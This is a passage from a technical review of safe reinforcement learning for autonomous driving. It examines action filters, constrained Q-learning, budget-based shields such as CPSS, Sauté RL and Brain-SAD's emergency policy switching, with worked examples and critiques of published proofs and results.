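| The policy step refers to the plain PPO objective | The objective with both penalties | Neither limit affects the policy |
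| The program stores the state, action and reward of each step | It also stores the cost | The cost critic has no data to learn from |
| Both multiplier learning rates, 0.01 and 0.025, have the label "short-term" | 0.01 for λ_S and 0.025 for λ_L | The reader cannot tell which rate applies to which limit |

The order of the learning rates supports the reading in the last row, because the initial short-term multiplier is also listed before the long-term one. If the rates were swapped, λ_S would pass 1.2 after 56 updates instead of 140.

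Hu and colleagues list their learning rates, network sizes and window length but not the budget b. Without it, readers cannot reconstruct how λ_L changed during training or tell whether the finished policy, with a mean cost of 1.31 per test drive, met its long-term limit. They also omit the thresholds for rule-safe states and the size of the validation network.

Correcting the misprints would not remove the zero solution or the bonuses, because both follow from equations that are consistent with one another. The experiments may have used a margin or a cut-off at zero that the manuscript omits, but only the code could show this. In August 2025, the public record of Hu and colleagues' manuscript listed the two versions from 2024, with no journal reference or link to code. They had submitted the revised version to the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals, but it appears not to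 have been published. Yang and colleagues link to code for their own method. That code may contain the thresholds that Hu and colleagues adopted, but it cannot show what budget they used or how they trained B.

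## Filtering actions while the policy learns

The penalties used by Hu and colleagues affect the policy only after the car has taken a dangerous action. An action filter checks each proposed action before the car takes it, and blocks or changes it if it is unsafe. The objective then needs no term or multiplier for the immediate limit, and the learner maximizes long-run return over the remaining actions.

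### Safe actions inside the value update

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, apply this idea to *Q-learning*, a method that suits problems with a handful of possible actions. The learner estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best action at every later step. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target. In ordinary Q-learning the target is

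r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

and Kalweit and colleagues' version is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′ in S(s′)

where S(s′) contains the actions that meet every limit in the next state s′. When the car drives, it takes the action in S(s) with the highest Q.

The restriction in the target matters because a filter also changes the value of earlier actions. Kalweit and colleagues show this with a small decision tree, which translates easily to driving. Suppose a car must choose between two routes. The first leads to a choice between an unsafe manoeuvre with a return of 3 and a safe one with a return of 1. The second is safe and has a return of 2. Ordinary Q-learning gives the first route a value of 3, so the car takes it. A filter added after learning then blocks the unsafe manoeuvre, and the car gets a return of 1. The restricted update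 excludes that manoeuvre during learning, so the first route has a value of 1 and the car takes the second, for a return of 2.

Q-learning with an infinite penalty for unsafe states would lead to the same choice, but more slowly. The restricted update needed 25 per cent fewer samples when the tree had one tempting unsafe branch, and up to 90 per cent fewer when it had ten. However, the comparison strongly favours the restricted update, because the designer tells it which actions are unsafe, while Q-learning has to try them.

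### Limits over a fixed number of steps

Some limits concern several actions together, such as fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds. For these, Kalweit and colleagues estimate C_h(s, a), the expected cost over the next h steps. The learner builds the estimates up from the shortest horizon, with these targets:

C₁(s, a): c

C_h(s, a): c + C_{h−1}(s′, a*)

Here c is the cost of the current step and a* is the permitted action with the highest Q in the next state. An action is safe if its estimated cost over the full horizon is within the limit.

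The total covers a fixed number of steps, so it stays finite without discounting, and the designer can write the limit in ordinary units, such as the number of lane changes. A discounted total would also depend on when the changes happen. With two-second steps and γ = 0.8, lane changes three and four steps from now count as 0.51 and 0.41. Together they count less than one immediate change, so no threshold on the discounted total separates one change from two.

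The estimate is still an average, so an action that has an equal chance of leading to no lane changes or four meets a limit of two. The estimate also comes from a neural network, whose errors can allow violations. In their experiments, Kalweit and colleagues use the estimate only for comfort. Their safety check instead uses a fixed model to predict the surrounding traffic.

### Lane changes in SUMO and on recorded motorways

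The simulated car in SUMO can keep its lane, move left or move right. SUMO's own controller handles acceleration and the distance to the vehicle in front. The reward depends on how close the car is to its desired speed. Besides passing the safety check, the car must move right when there is a gap of at least 10 seconds in both its own lane and the lane to its right. Its expected number of lane changes in 10 seconds must also not exceed two.

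Kalweit and colleagues compared their method with a filter added after learning, penalties in the reward and penalties in the Q-network's loss. For each penalty method, they first tried 50 random settings of the penalty weights. They then trained every method ten times, for 2.5 million updates each time, on the same 500,000 steps collected by a random policy. They tested each method with 20 to 80 vehicles on the road.

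Only the restricted update kept the car within all three limits at every step, and the car also drove fast. When the filter was added after learning, the car did not change lanes in any of the ten runs. The penalty settings led to either fast driving with many violations or slow driving with few.

These violations concern lane discipline and comfort. In the search for penalty weights, both penalty methods chose actions with the safety filter on, so they had no safety violations either. The experiment therefore shows that a filter inside the update produces better driving than one added later, but not that it leads to fewer crashes. It also gives no evidence about unsafe training episodes, because the learners never drove during training. Kalweit and colleagues do not report how often the random policy crashed while it collected the data.

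They also trained on HighD, a set of 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways. They extracted the five seconds before and after each lane change, which gave about 20,000 steps with 5,000 lane changes. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, the policy trained on these recordings performed as well as the one trained in simulation. With 50 or more vehicles, the two differed more.

### What the convergence proof needs

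Kalweit and colleagues present a proof that a related procedure, constrained policy iteration, converges to the best deterministic policy within the limits. Each round starts from the current policy π. It finds the actions that lead to no violation within H steps if π continues afterwards, and in each state it switches to the most valuable of them. To show that the new policy is at least as good as the old one, the proof begins with

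V(s) ≤ max Q(s, a), with the maximum over π's safe actions in s

V(s) is the value of the action π takes, so the inequality is guaranteed only if that action is safe, which the proof does not state as an assumption. Suppose π takes the first route in the example and then the unsafe manoeuvre. At the manoeuvre, V(s) is 3 but the only safe action is worth 1, so the inequality fails.

If training starts with a policy that obeys the limits on single actions, and every state has at least one safe action, every later policy also obeys the limits. The procedure is then ordinary policy iteration restricted to safe actions, and its convergence is a standard result.

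Multi-step limits are harder because an action's safety depends on the rest of the policy, which changes in the same round. Suppose π never changes lanes and the limit is two changes in five steps. A single change followed by π is acceptable everywhere. If slow vehicles alternate between two lanes, the new policy may swerve around each one and change lanes five times in five steps. In the next round, even keeping the lane now may lead to four changes later, in which case no action meets the limit.

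When the safe set is empty, the update has no target and the car has no action to take. The SUMO experiments avoid this problem by treating driving straight as always safe and ranking safety above the other two limits. But driving straight is not safe for the car in the earlier example, which is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle. A filter needs either a fallback for such states or a way to keep the car in states it can recover from. Isele and colleagues use waiting as the fallback, which works because their car starts from a standstill at a junction.

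### The robust action governor

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that keeps the car in recoverable states. The paper applies it to adaptive cruise control, in which the car sets its own acceleration to follow another vehicle. The target headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, is 1.5 seconds, and the headway must stay between 1 and 2 seconds. Below 5 m/s, headway is calculated using a speed of 5 m/s.

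The governor needs a linear model of the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed:

next state = A × state + B × own acceleration + E × lead vehicle's acceleration

where A, B and E are fixed matrices. Each step lasts 0.5 seconds. The car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², and the model assumes that the lead vehicle never exceeds 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

Before training, a program calculates a safe set by the same kind of backward procedure that Guan and Li describe. A state stays in the set only if the car has an action that leads to another state in the set for every permitted acceleration of the lead vehicle. At every step on the road, the governor solves an optimization problem to find the acceleration closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. If the proposed acceleration already meets it, the governor leaves it unchanged.

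Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 metres, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s², the headway after one step is 10.06/11 ≈ 0.91 seconds, which violates the limit. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² would give a headway of exactly 1 second.

Checking only the next step is not enough, however. Below 5 m/s the required gap stays at 5 metres. A car that reaches 5 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, still closing at 1.5 m/s, will come about 0.75 metres too close even if it brakes fully. The safe set excludes that state and the earlier states that lead to it, so the governor may have to reduce the acceleration further.

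In 20 experiments, Li, Li and colleagues recorded no violations during training with the governor. Conventional learning had frequent violations at first and occasional ones afterwards. The comparison exaggerates the safety benefit, because both learners started from a controller that aims for a headway of 2.5 seconds, which violates the upper limit but leaves the car more space than necessary.

The guarantee also depends on the model's bound on the lead vehicle's acceleration. The researchers took this bound from a standard test cycle for city driving, and drew the lead vehicle's movements in training from the same cycle. An emergency stop would exceed the bound. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s with a headway of 1.5 seconds, and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², it stops after 33.3 metres. Even if the car brakes fully from the same moment, it needs 66.7 metres to stop and has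 only 63.3, so it hits the lead vehicle at about 4.5 m/s. The program also ran only ten rounds of the backward calculation, which cover five seconds of driving. Beyond five seconds, the guarantee holds only if further rounds would not have added any states.

The optimization takes about 30 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for a car with three state variables. A junction with several other vehicles needs a simpler check. Isele and colleagues assume that each vehicle keeps its speed, surround its predicted position with a margin that grows over time, and block whichever of their car's three possible accelerations would bring it into one of these regions. They recorded no collisions in 20,000 training simulations. If we treat the simulations as independent, this suggests that the average collision rate during training was below about 0.015 per cent.

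Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. In their worked example, the probability that a vehicle leaves its margin is at most about 0.9 per cent. To get this figure, they assume that other drivers steer away from danger and that prediction errors are equally likely in both directions.

All these checks rely on current information. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops filters that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA, a driving simulator with detailed physics.

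### Storing the proposed or the executed action

When the governor reduces a proposed acceleration from 2 to 0.5 m/s², the learner can store either value with the reward that follows, and the choice affects what it learns.

If the learner stores the proposed action, 2 m/s², it learns the value of proposing 2 m/s² in a car with a filter. The filter reduces proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², so they all have the same value and the learner has no reason to prefer the smallest. Li, Li and colleagues store the proposal because the learner can then explore every action, which they expect to help convergence. If the learner instead stores the filtered action, 0.5 m/s², it gets accurate information about that action but none about 2 m/s². The network may then keep overestimating the value of 2 m/s², and the policy may keep proposing it.

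PPO has to store the action that the policy proposed, because its ratio ρ compares the probabilities of that action under the new and old policies. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives this rule for all methods that learn only from the current policy's own drives. Methods that reuse older experience can store either the proposed or the filtered action.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action. It trains the critic on the executed action and filters the next proposal before calculating the target, much as Kalweit and colleagues restrict the maximum to safe actions. It also penalizes the policy for proposals that need correction, to discourage them. The designer must again choose a weight for this penalty, but a poor choice does not let unsafe actions through the filter.

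The location of the filter also affects learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares a filter that is part of the environment with one that is the last layer of the policy network. In both cases, several unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action. If the filter is a layer, the training signal has to pass through it. When the filter reduces a proposal of 2 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², a small change to the proposal does not change the executed action, so the signal for that change is zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns an approximation of its effect, and the loss of information was less harmful in the experiments.

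Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints*, use a smoother correction. Their policy includes terms that push the action away from a limit more strongly as the car approaches it, and learning adjusts the strength of these terms. Like the governor, the method needs a model of the vehicle. They tested it on two real vehicles.

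### Less exploration and dependence on the filter

A filter keeps the learner out of parts of the state space, and Kushwaha and colleagues warn that this can make the policy too conservative. A cautious filter also blocks some safe actions. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their wide margins may keep the policy from performing as well as possible. A narrower margin would allow more safe actions but give less protection against bad predictions.

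*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that a policy trained behind a safety filter, without any knowledge of that filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof covers performance in the limit of training, not how long training takes. A policy also cannot gain the return from a safe manoeuvre that an overcautious filter always blocks.

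Filters can also speed up learning, because the learner spends less time in states that a good driver would never enter. Li, Li and colleagues report faster learning with the governor. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) finds the same for a drifting car with a policy that proposes the curvature of its path. At first the filter changed the proposals heavily, but the car still strayed so far from the path that episodes ended early. Later the policy proposed smoother paths and the filter intervened less.

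Fewer interventions do not prove that the policy can drive safely without the filter. A policy that has always had a filter may never have learned to brake in time, because the filter braked for it. *Safety Filtering While Training* notes this dependence but considers it harmless if the finished car keeps the filter. The dependence matters if the filter fails or the manufacturer removes it to save computing time. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest filtering heavily early in training, then gradually reducing the filtering as the policy learns to meet the constraints itself. During that transition, the car again depends on a policy with no guarantee of safety.

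*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a filter to a policy trained without one also causes trouble, because the policy then acts suboptimally, as in the example of the two routes. It proposes simulating further training with a model that includes the filter, so that the policy can adapt before its next real action. However, the model cannot fully capture how the filter behaves when the surroundings change.

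*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) also adds a component after training. The researchers train a policy in highway-env with a separate multiplier for each state, then use the policy's planned path as the starting point for a controller that optimizes the car's next movements. In light traffic, the share of test drives with a collision or road departure fell from 30.8 per cent with the policy alone to 21.5 per cent with the controller added. In dense traffic, it fell from 54.0 to 35.3 per cent. The controller was not active during training, so it could not prevent unsafe episodes then.

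### Filters in recent driving research

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several filters. Some block a proposed manoeuvre if no safe acceleration exists for it. They also include the blocked action in the policy update, which gives the learner information it would otherwise lack. Others hand control to a rule-based driver when the learned value estimates are too uncertain.

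*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 11 Q-networks in CARLA. The car can go faster, go slower, hold its speed or change lanes. A table lists which of these four actions are safe, depending on the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes. The first network chooses among all four actions. If its choice is unsafe according to the table, a second network chooses among the other three. If that choice is also unsafe, a third chooses between the last two.

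If all the distances are too short, the table allows the car only to hold its speed. This protects it from a rear impact but makes a frontal one much more severe. The car in the earlier example, 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle and with another vehicle close behind it, would hit the stopped vehicle at 20 m/s instead of 6.3 m/s.

Each network stores the executed action, but its target takes the maximum over all its own actions, including those that the table may reject in the next state. A network can therefore still overvalue a route because of a manoeuvre that the filter will block. Kalweit and colleagues designed their update to exclude such actions from the maximum.

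The main comparison is with a single network that tries its actions in order of value until one passes the safety check. In the forced-change scenarios below, other vehicles may suddenly move into the car's lane. Each cell gives the collision-free rate during training, then the share of test drives without a collision.

| Scenario | No filter | One network with a safety check | Up to 11 networks |
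|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0.000 / 8.6% | 1.000 / 100% | 1.000 / 100% |
| Merging | 0.000 / 97.3% | 0.998 / 100% | 1.000 / 100% |
| Exiting | 0.000 / 62.1% | 0.996 / 99.7% | 1.000 / 100% |
| Two lanes, forced changes | 0.000 / 5.0% | 0.755 / 38.0% | 1.000 / 92.9% |
| Merging, forced changes | 0.047 / 62.0% | 0.364 / 89.7% | 1.000 / 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced changes | 0.000 / 27.5% | 0.199 / 66.6% | 1.000 / 92.7% |

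In ordinary traffic, the simple check prevented collisions almost as well as the larger system, but it took the motorway exit in only 42.3 per cent of test drives, against 80.2 per cent for the larger system. It was also much worse at preventing collisions when other vehicles changed lanes abruptly, which a check of current distances cannot predict.

The training figures are hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues first define the rate as the share of training episodes without a collision, but later call it the number of training collisions. If it is a share, the unfiltered learner crashed in every merging episode during training, yet its finished policy avoided a collision in 97.3 per cent of test drives. By contrast, the larger system had no training collisions in the forced-change scenarios despite still trying random actions, but its finished policy crashed in 5 to 7 per cent of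 test drives.

The traffic was also slow for a motorway. The car's top speed was 10 m/s, the other vehicles started at 5 to 6 m/s, and the program read their exact positions from the simulator. A filter on a real motorway would have to handle sensor errors and much longer stopping distances.

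## Controllers that adjust or switch limits during a drive

A filter with a fixed rule applies the same check throughout a drive, whatever has happened so far. Two newer designs change the limit during the drive. One uses the car's remaining budget to calculate how much danger to allow now. The other switches to a second policy when it predicts trouble.

### A limit calculated from the remaining budget

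Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS). Let B be the budget for a drive of T steps, and let C be the cost so far. At step t, the basic allowance for the next action is

(B − C)/(T − t)

The published formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The shield multiplies the allowance by a factor between 0 and 1, which falls when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the proposed action's predicted cost is within this adjusted allowance, the car carries out the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action, which in the experiments is the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk.

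For a budget of 10 and 100 steps, numbered from 0 to 99, the basic allowance is:

| Situation | Remaining budget | Remaining steps | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Step 50, after a cost of 6 | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Step 50, after no cost | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Last step, after no cost | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If some fallback action always costs no more than the allowance, the car cannot exceed its budget. Let R be the remaining budget and n the number of remaining steps. The next action costs at most R/n, so at least

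R − R/n = R(n − 1)/n

remains afterwards. This is never negative, and the same argument applies at every later step. The traffic factor can only lower the cost further. The total therefore stays within B on every single drive, which is stronger than a long-horizon constraint on the average.

Tomashevskiy's proof requires the allowances of all the steps to add up to no more than the budget, but this condition can easily fail. On a drive with no cost, the allowances in the example add up to 10 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1), or about 52. The total cost still stays within the budget, because the step-by-step argument depends only on the costs the car incurs.

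Both proofs assume accurate cost predictions and a feasible fallback. For the car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a stopped vehicle, the fallback can only reduce the speed of the crash. If such a crash takes the total cost over the budget, the allowance becomes negative. No action can then pass the check, and the car uses the fallback for the rest of the drive.

### Why the allowance grows

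According to Tomashevskiy, the shield can be lenient early in a drive, when much of the budget remains, and tightens after costs have accumulated. The formula has the opposite effect. If the allowance is a, the action costs c and n steps remain, the next allowance is

a + (a − c)/(n − 1)

The shield permits only actions with c ≤ a, so the basic allowance never falls. It stays the same if the car uses all of it and rises if the car uses less. In the example, the basic allowance is at least 0.1 at step 50, so the car cannot have used more than 5 of its budget by then. The allowance of 0.08 can occur only if the fallback has failed or a prediction was too low. When the shield works as intended, only the traffic factor can make the shield stricter.

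Unspent budget therefore permits a dangerous action late in the drive. Suppose each step of contact with another vehicle has the maximum cost of 1. After 90 steps without any cost, the allowance is 10/10 = 1, so the shield no longer blocks anything. The car could stay in contact with another vehicle for all ten remaining steps and use exactly its full budget. A traffic factor of 0.5 would block contact until the last five steps. The factor would have to be below 0.1 to block contact on the last step as well.

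A designer could add a ceiling, for example by using the smaller of the allowance and 0.2 as the limit. The budget proof would still hold as long as a fallback action met this lower limit. But the ceiling is an ordinary immediate constraint, and the designer can't derive its value from the budget.

The formula also requires the length of the drive in advance. If a traffic jam extends the drive beyond T steps, the denominator is no longer positive. Setting T to 1,000 instead of 100 as a precaution reduces the first allowance from 0.1 to 0.01, so the car starts out much more cautiously than it needs to on a short trip.

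### Results in highway-env

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. The same network drove with and without the shield in four highway-env tasks, each at four levels of change in traffic density and in how nearby vehicles interact. The table gives the collision rates averaged over the four levels.

| Task | Without the shield | With the shield | Reduction |
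|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 | 89.3% |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 | 94.1% |
| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 | 83.8% |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 | 96.3% |
| Mean | 0.0822 | 0.0069 | 91.6% |

The shield was less effective when traffic changed more. Averaged over the four tasks, the shielded collision rate was 0.0015 in unchanging traffic, but 0.013 and 0.010 at the two highest levels of change.

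The experiment compares the shielded network only with an unshielded one. Tomashevskiy argues that a fixed threshold is too weak in dense traffic or too strict in light traffic, but did not test a shield with a fixed threshold. The results therefore cannot show whether the budget calculation or the traffic factor contributed anything. A constant limit of 0.1 with the same fallback might have prevented as many collisions. The paper also does not report the budgets or the share of steps on which the shield intervened, so readers cannot tell whether the allowance ever grew large enough to permit a dangerous action.

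The results do not include rewards either. Tomashevskiy instead gives a theoretical bound on the lost return, ηΔ/(1 − γ), where η is the highest probability of an intervention at any step and Δ is the most that one intervention can change the reward. With η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5 points. However, the bound includes only the reward lost at the moment of the intervention. It omits later losses, such as the reward a car may lose for many seconds after it brakes while merging and misses its gap.

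The car's minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic level. On the highway at the highest traffic level, it fell from 13.88 to 11.50. Tomashevskiy concludes that the shield blocks dangerous actions without imposing unnecessarily wide gaps. This is possible, but the measured proximity risk in the same test fell from 1.000 to 0.030, when closer driving should have raised it if the safety margin were fixed. The shield's margin changes with traffic, so the two risk figures may not be comparable.

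Some of the published numbers also look like copying errors. At the highest level, the shielded car on the racetrack has a collision rate of 0.0045, a proximity risk of 0.0453 and a minimum distance of 4.53, and the digits match in the same way at two other levels. In the merging task, all three measures have identical standard deviations, although one is a distance and another is a rate. Someone should rerun the accompanying code before relying on the 91.6 per cent figure. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only the finished policy, not unsafe episodes during training.

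### Checking the budget against predicted future cost

The shield divides the budget equally among the remaining steps, but danger is rarely spread evenly over a drive. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a cost critic to predict the total future cost of each candidate action and compares it with the whole remaining budget. Its standard version makes actions whose predicted cost exceeds that budget less likely but does not rule them out.

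Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the equal share for the next step is 0.1. Entering a crowded junction has no immediate cost but a predicted future cost of 3. CPSS allows it because it checks only the immediate cost, while the critic-based method discourages it. Passing close to a parked van has an immediate cost of 0.5 and no future cost, so CPSS blocks it and the critic-based method allows it.

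*ProSh* (2025) also tracks a remaining budget and allocates it among the possible actions according to their estimated costs. If every action would exceed the budget, the car takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. These methods can react before a cost occurs, but they depend on the critic's accuracy. Even with these methods, a generous budget can permit a crash. If 10 remains and a crash costs 1, comparing that cost with the whole budget may allow the crash at any point in the drive, whereas CPSS allows it only near the end.

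### Teaching the policy how much budget remains

CPSS changes actions after the policy has chosen them, and the policy receives no information about why. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can learn to drive differently when little is left. In the paper's experiments, each step's cost is subtracted from the budget, and once the remainder is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the ordinary reward at every later step. The learning algorithm does not change, and the paper applies the method to both PPO and soft actor-critic.

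A policy trained with Sauté RL can learn when to use its budget. Suppose passing a parked van at step 20 incurs a cost of 3 in a single step, and the car has used none of its budget of 10. CPSS would block the manoeuvre because the allowance for that step is only 10/80 = 0.125. The Sauté RL policy could pass the van and drive more cautiously afterwards.

With an infinite penalty, the budget applies to each drive instead of to the average across drives. In the earlier example of a fast and a cautious policy, an average budget of 0.01 allows fast driving on 20 per cent of drives. If each collision counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 0.01 per drive allows no fast driving, because a single collision exceeds it.

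A computer cannot train with an infinite penalty, however, and a finite one again requires choosing a weight. If a crash leads to a total loss of less than 400 points, the fast policy still has the higher expected score, and at 400 the two policies tie. Sootla and colleagues tested a range of penalties on a simulated double pendulum. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but at 10,000 and above the number rose again, which they attribute to numerical problems.

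In a test on the double pendulum, a policy that was not given its remaining budget became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and performed the task far worse. Providing the remaining budget also lets one policy work with several budgets. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 met budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

None of these experiments involved driving. In the Safety Gym tasks, a few runs still exceeded the budget, and some others lost much of their task performance. The method has the same weakness as CPSS at the end of a drive, because the policy has no safety incentive to avoid a contact with a safety cost of 1 when 10 remains in the budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent violations during training, since the learner discovers the penalty by exceeding the budget.

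*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) combines the two approaches. A shield checks actions, while a soft actor-critic learner receives the remaining budget and the step number. The step number lets the policy distinguish a large remaining budget early in an episode from the same budget near the end. In a fixed environment, a single budget of 0.001 covers all of training instead of resetting each episode.

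### Switching between two policies in Brain-SAD

In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) train one policy for ordinary driving and another for emergencies. The system consists of standard neural networks and a few equations, though they describe it in terms of fear, brain regions and neurotransmitters. They tested it in SUMO at junctions without traffic lights, where it made a decision about every 0.1 seconds.

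The system first predicts what will happen if the ordinary policy continues. Several neural networks, together called an *ensemble*, each predict the car's next state, the uncertainty of that prediction and the probability of a collision. Each network then uses its predicted state to predict the following one, and so on for a fixed number of steps. The program combines the average results into a danger score:

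F = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

where β is between 0 and 1. The score feeds two running signals, one for danger and one for safety:

D = η₁ × previous D + γ₁F

S = η₂ × previous S + γ₂(1 − F)

A gate converts the weighted difference between S and D into a number between 0 and 1. The ordinary policy drives when this number is above 0.5, and the emergency policy takes over when it is below 0.5. The program learns η and γ from recorded drives.

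The ordinary policy has a cost constraint. For several candidate actions, reward critics estimate the future return Q, and cost critics estimate the future cost. The program combines this cost with the danger score of the action to get a total danger cost Ψ. It then multiplies the probability of each action by

exp((Q − λΨ)/k)

where λ is the multiplier and k controls how strongly the probabilities change, and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a car is equally likely to enter a junction, with Q = 5 and Ψ = 3, or to wait, with Q = 4 and Ψ = 1. If k = 1, the probability of entering becomes 73 per cent with λ = 0, but only 27 per cent with λ = 1. The policy then learns to reproduce the new probabilities. The limit applies to the average Ψ in the current state, so it is closer to the per-state constraints of Ma and colleagues than to a budget for the whole drive.

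The emergency policy proposes a steering angle and an acceleration, and a calculation then corrects the proposal. The calculation considers vehicles that are close, approaching and below a time-to-collision threshold. For each of them, the required deceleration is

v²/(2(d − d_min))

where v is the closing speed, d is the distance and d_min is the smallest permitted distance. The car must brake at least as hard as the most demanding vehicle requires, and the program chooses the permitted action closest to the proposal. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a distance of 15 metres and a minimum of 2 metres, the required deceleration is 3.8 m/s². The program would correct a proposal to brake at 1 m/s² but leave one to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged.

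This correction uses a fixed formula, so it can work from the first training episode. The gate relies on an ensemble that must first learn to recognise danger from recorded drives, including collisions, so some unsafe training episodes are likely before the gate becomes reliable.

### Missed dangers and late handovers

An emergency policy helps only if the gate activates it. Brain-SAD's uncertainty term averages each network's estimate of the uncertainty in its own prediction, but does not measure how much the predictions differ between networks. If every network predicts with low uncertainty that an approaching car will give way, the danger score stays low, even if the training data included no drivers like this one.

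Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, instead restrict the car's actions according to how much ten Q-networks disagree. They train each network on a different selection of the same experience. For each action, they divide the standard deviation of the ten value estimates by their mean, and the car may take the action only if this ratio is below 0.2. They chose 0.2 because the ratio averaged about 0.04 for the actions chosen in familiar test drives and was below 0.15 in 99 per cent of cases. If no action qualifies, the car gives way and can brake at up to 10 m/s², twice the normal limit.

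The fallback eliminated all collisions in traffic like that used for training and most collisions in unfamiliar traffic, so disagreement is a useful warning but does not catch every danger. An earlier highway version, described in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), also avoided collisions in unfamiliar situations where an ordinary deep Q-network crashed. In the intersection study, Hoel and colleagues used the fallback only after training, so it could not prevent unsafe training episodes.

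In the *simplex architecture*, an older design for switching controllers, a simple safety controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one when a monitor predicts danger. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) apply it to a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. At each control step, their program calculates a region containing every position the car could reach within a short time, given bounds on the disturbances, and switches controllers if this region overlaps an obstacle or another car's predicted path. The calculation deliberately overestimates the region, so its approximations cause false alarms instead of missed dangers. But the method assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, and Musau and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the model's quality.

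The gate must also act early enough for the emergency policy to succeed. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the handover must happen at least that far from a stopped vehicle. In Brain-SAD, the running signals can delay the handover. Suppose both values of η are 0.8, both values of γ are 0.2, and the gate simply compares D with S. After a long quiet period with F = 0.1, D is 0.1 and S is 0.9. If F jumps to 0.9, D rises to 0.26, 0.39, 0.49 and 0.57 over the next four steps, while S falls by the same amounts. The gate switches only at the fourth step, 0.3 seconds after the first. The car travels another 6 metres in that time, so the danger score must jump while the car is still at least 39.3 metres from the stopped vehicle.

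Correcting the emergency action cannot make up for a late handover. At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 30 metres, with a minimum distance of 2 metres, the formula gives a required deceleration of 7.1 m/s², which the car cannot achieve. Braking can also be the wrong response. Guan and Li describe a case where accelerating let the car avoid a vehicle coming from the side.

The gate's training may add false alarms. One part of the training objective pushes the gate towards the emergency policy at every recorded step of a drive that ended in a collision, and towards the ordinary policy at every step of a drive that did not. This gives a quiet stretch of road 30 seconds before a crash the same label as the last second, and it counts a near miss as safe. Other parts of the objective, which use the reward and the danger score, may correct some of these errors.

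### Rapid switching

The ordinary policy may accelerate towards a slower vehicle until the gate switches to the emergency policy, which brakes. The danger score then falls, and the ordinary policy accelerates again. If this cycle takes only a fraction of a second, the car jerks back and forth and confuses the driver behind. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) calls this frequent switching *chattering* and notes that it can strain the machinery. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that switching can even make a system unstable when each controller would be stable on its own.

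The usual remedy for rapid switching is a *dwell time*, a minimum period before the next switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* also describes an average dwell time, which permits some quick switches if the others are far enough apart. In a simulation in *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022), a system with a dwell time of one step oscillated around its switching threshold, but with 30 steps it settled after a single switch to the fallback. Musau and colleagues also use 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. Their car returns to the main controller only after that controller's proposed actions have passed the safety check for all 30 periods.

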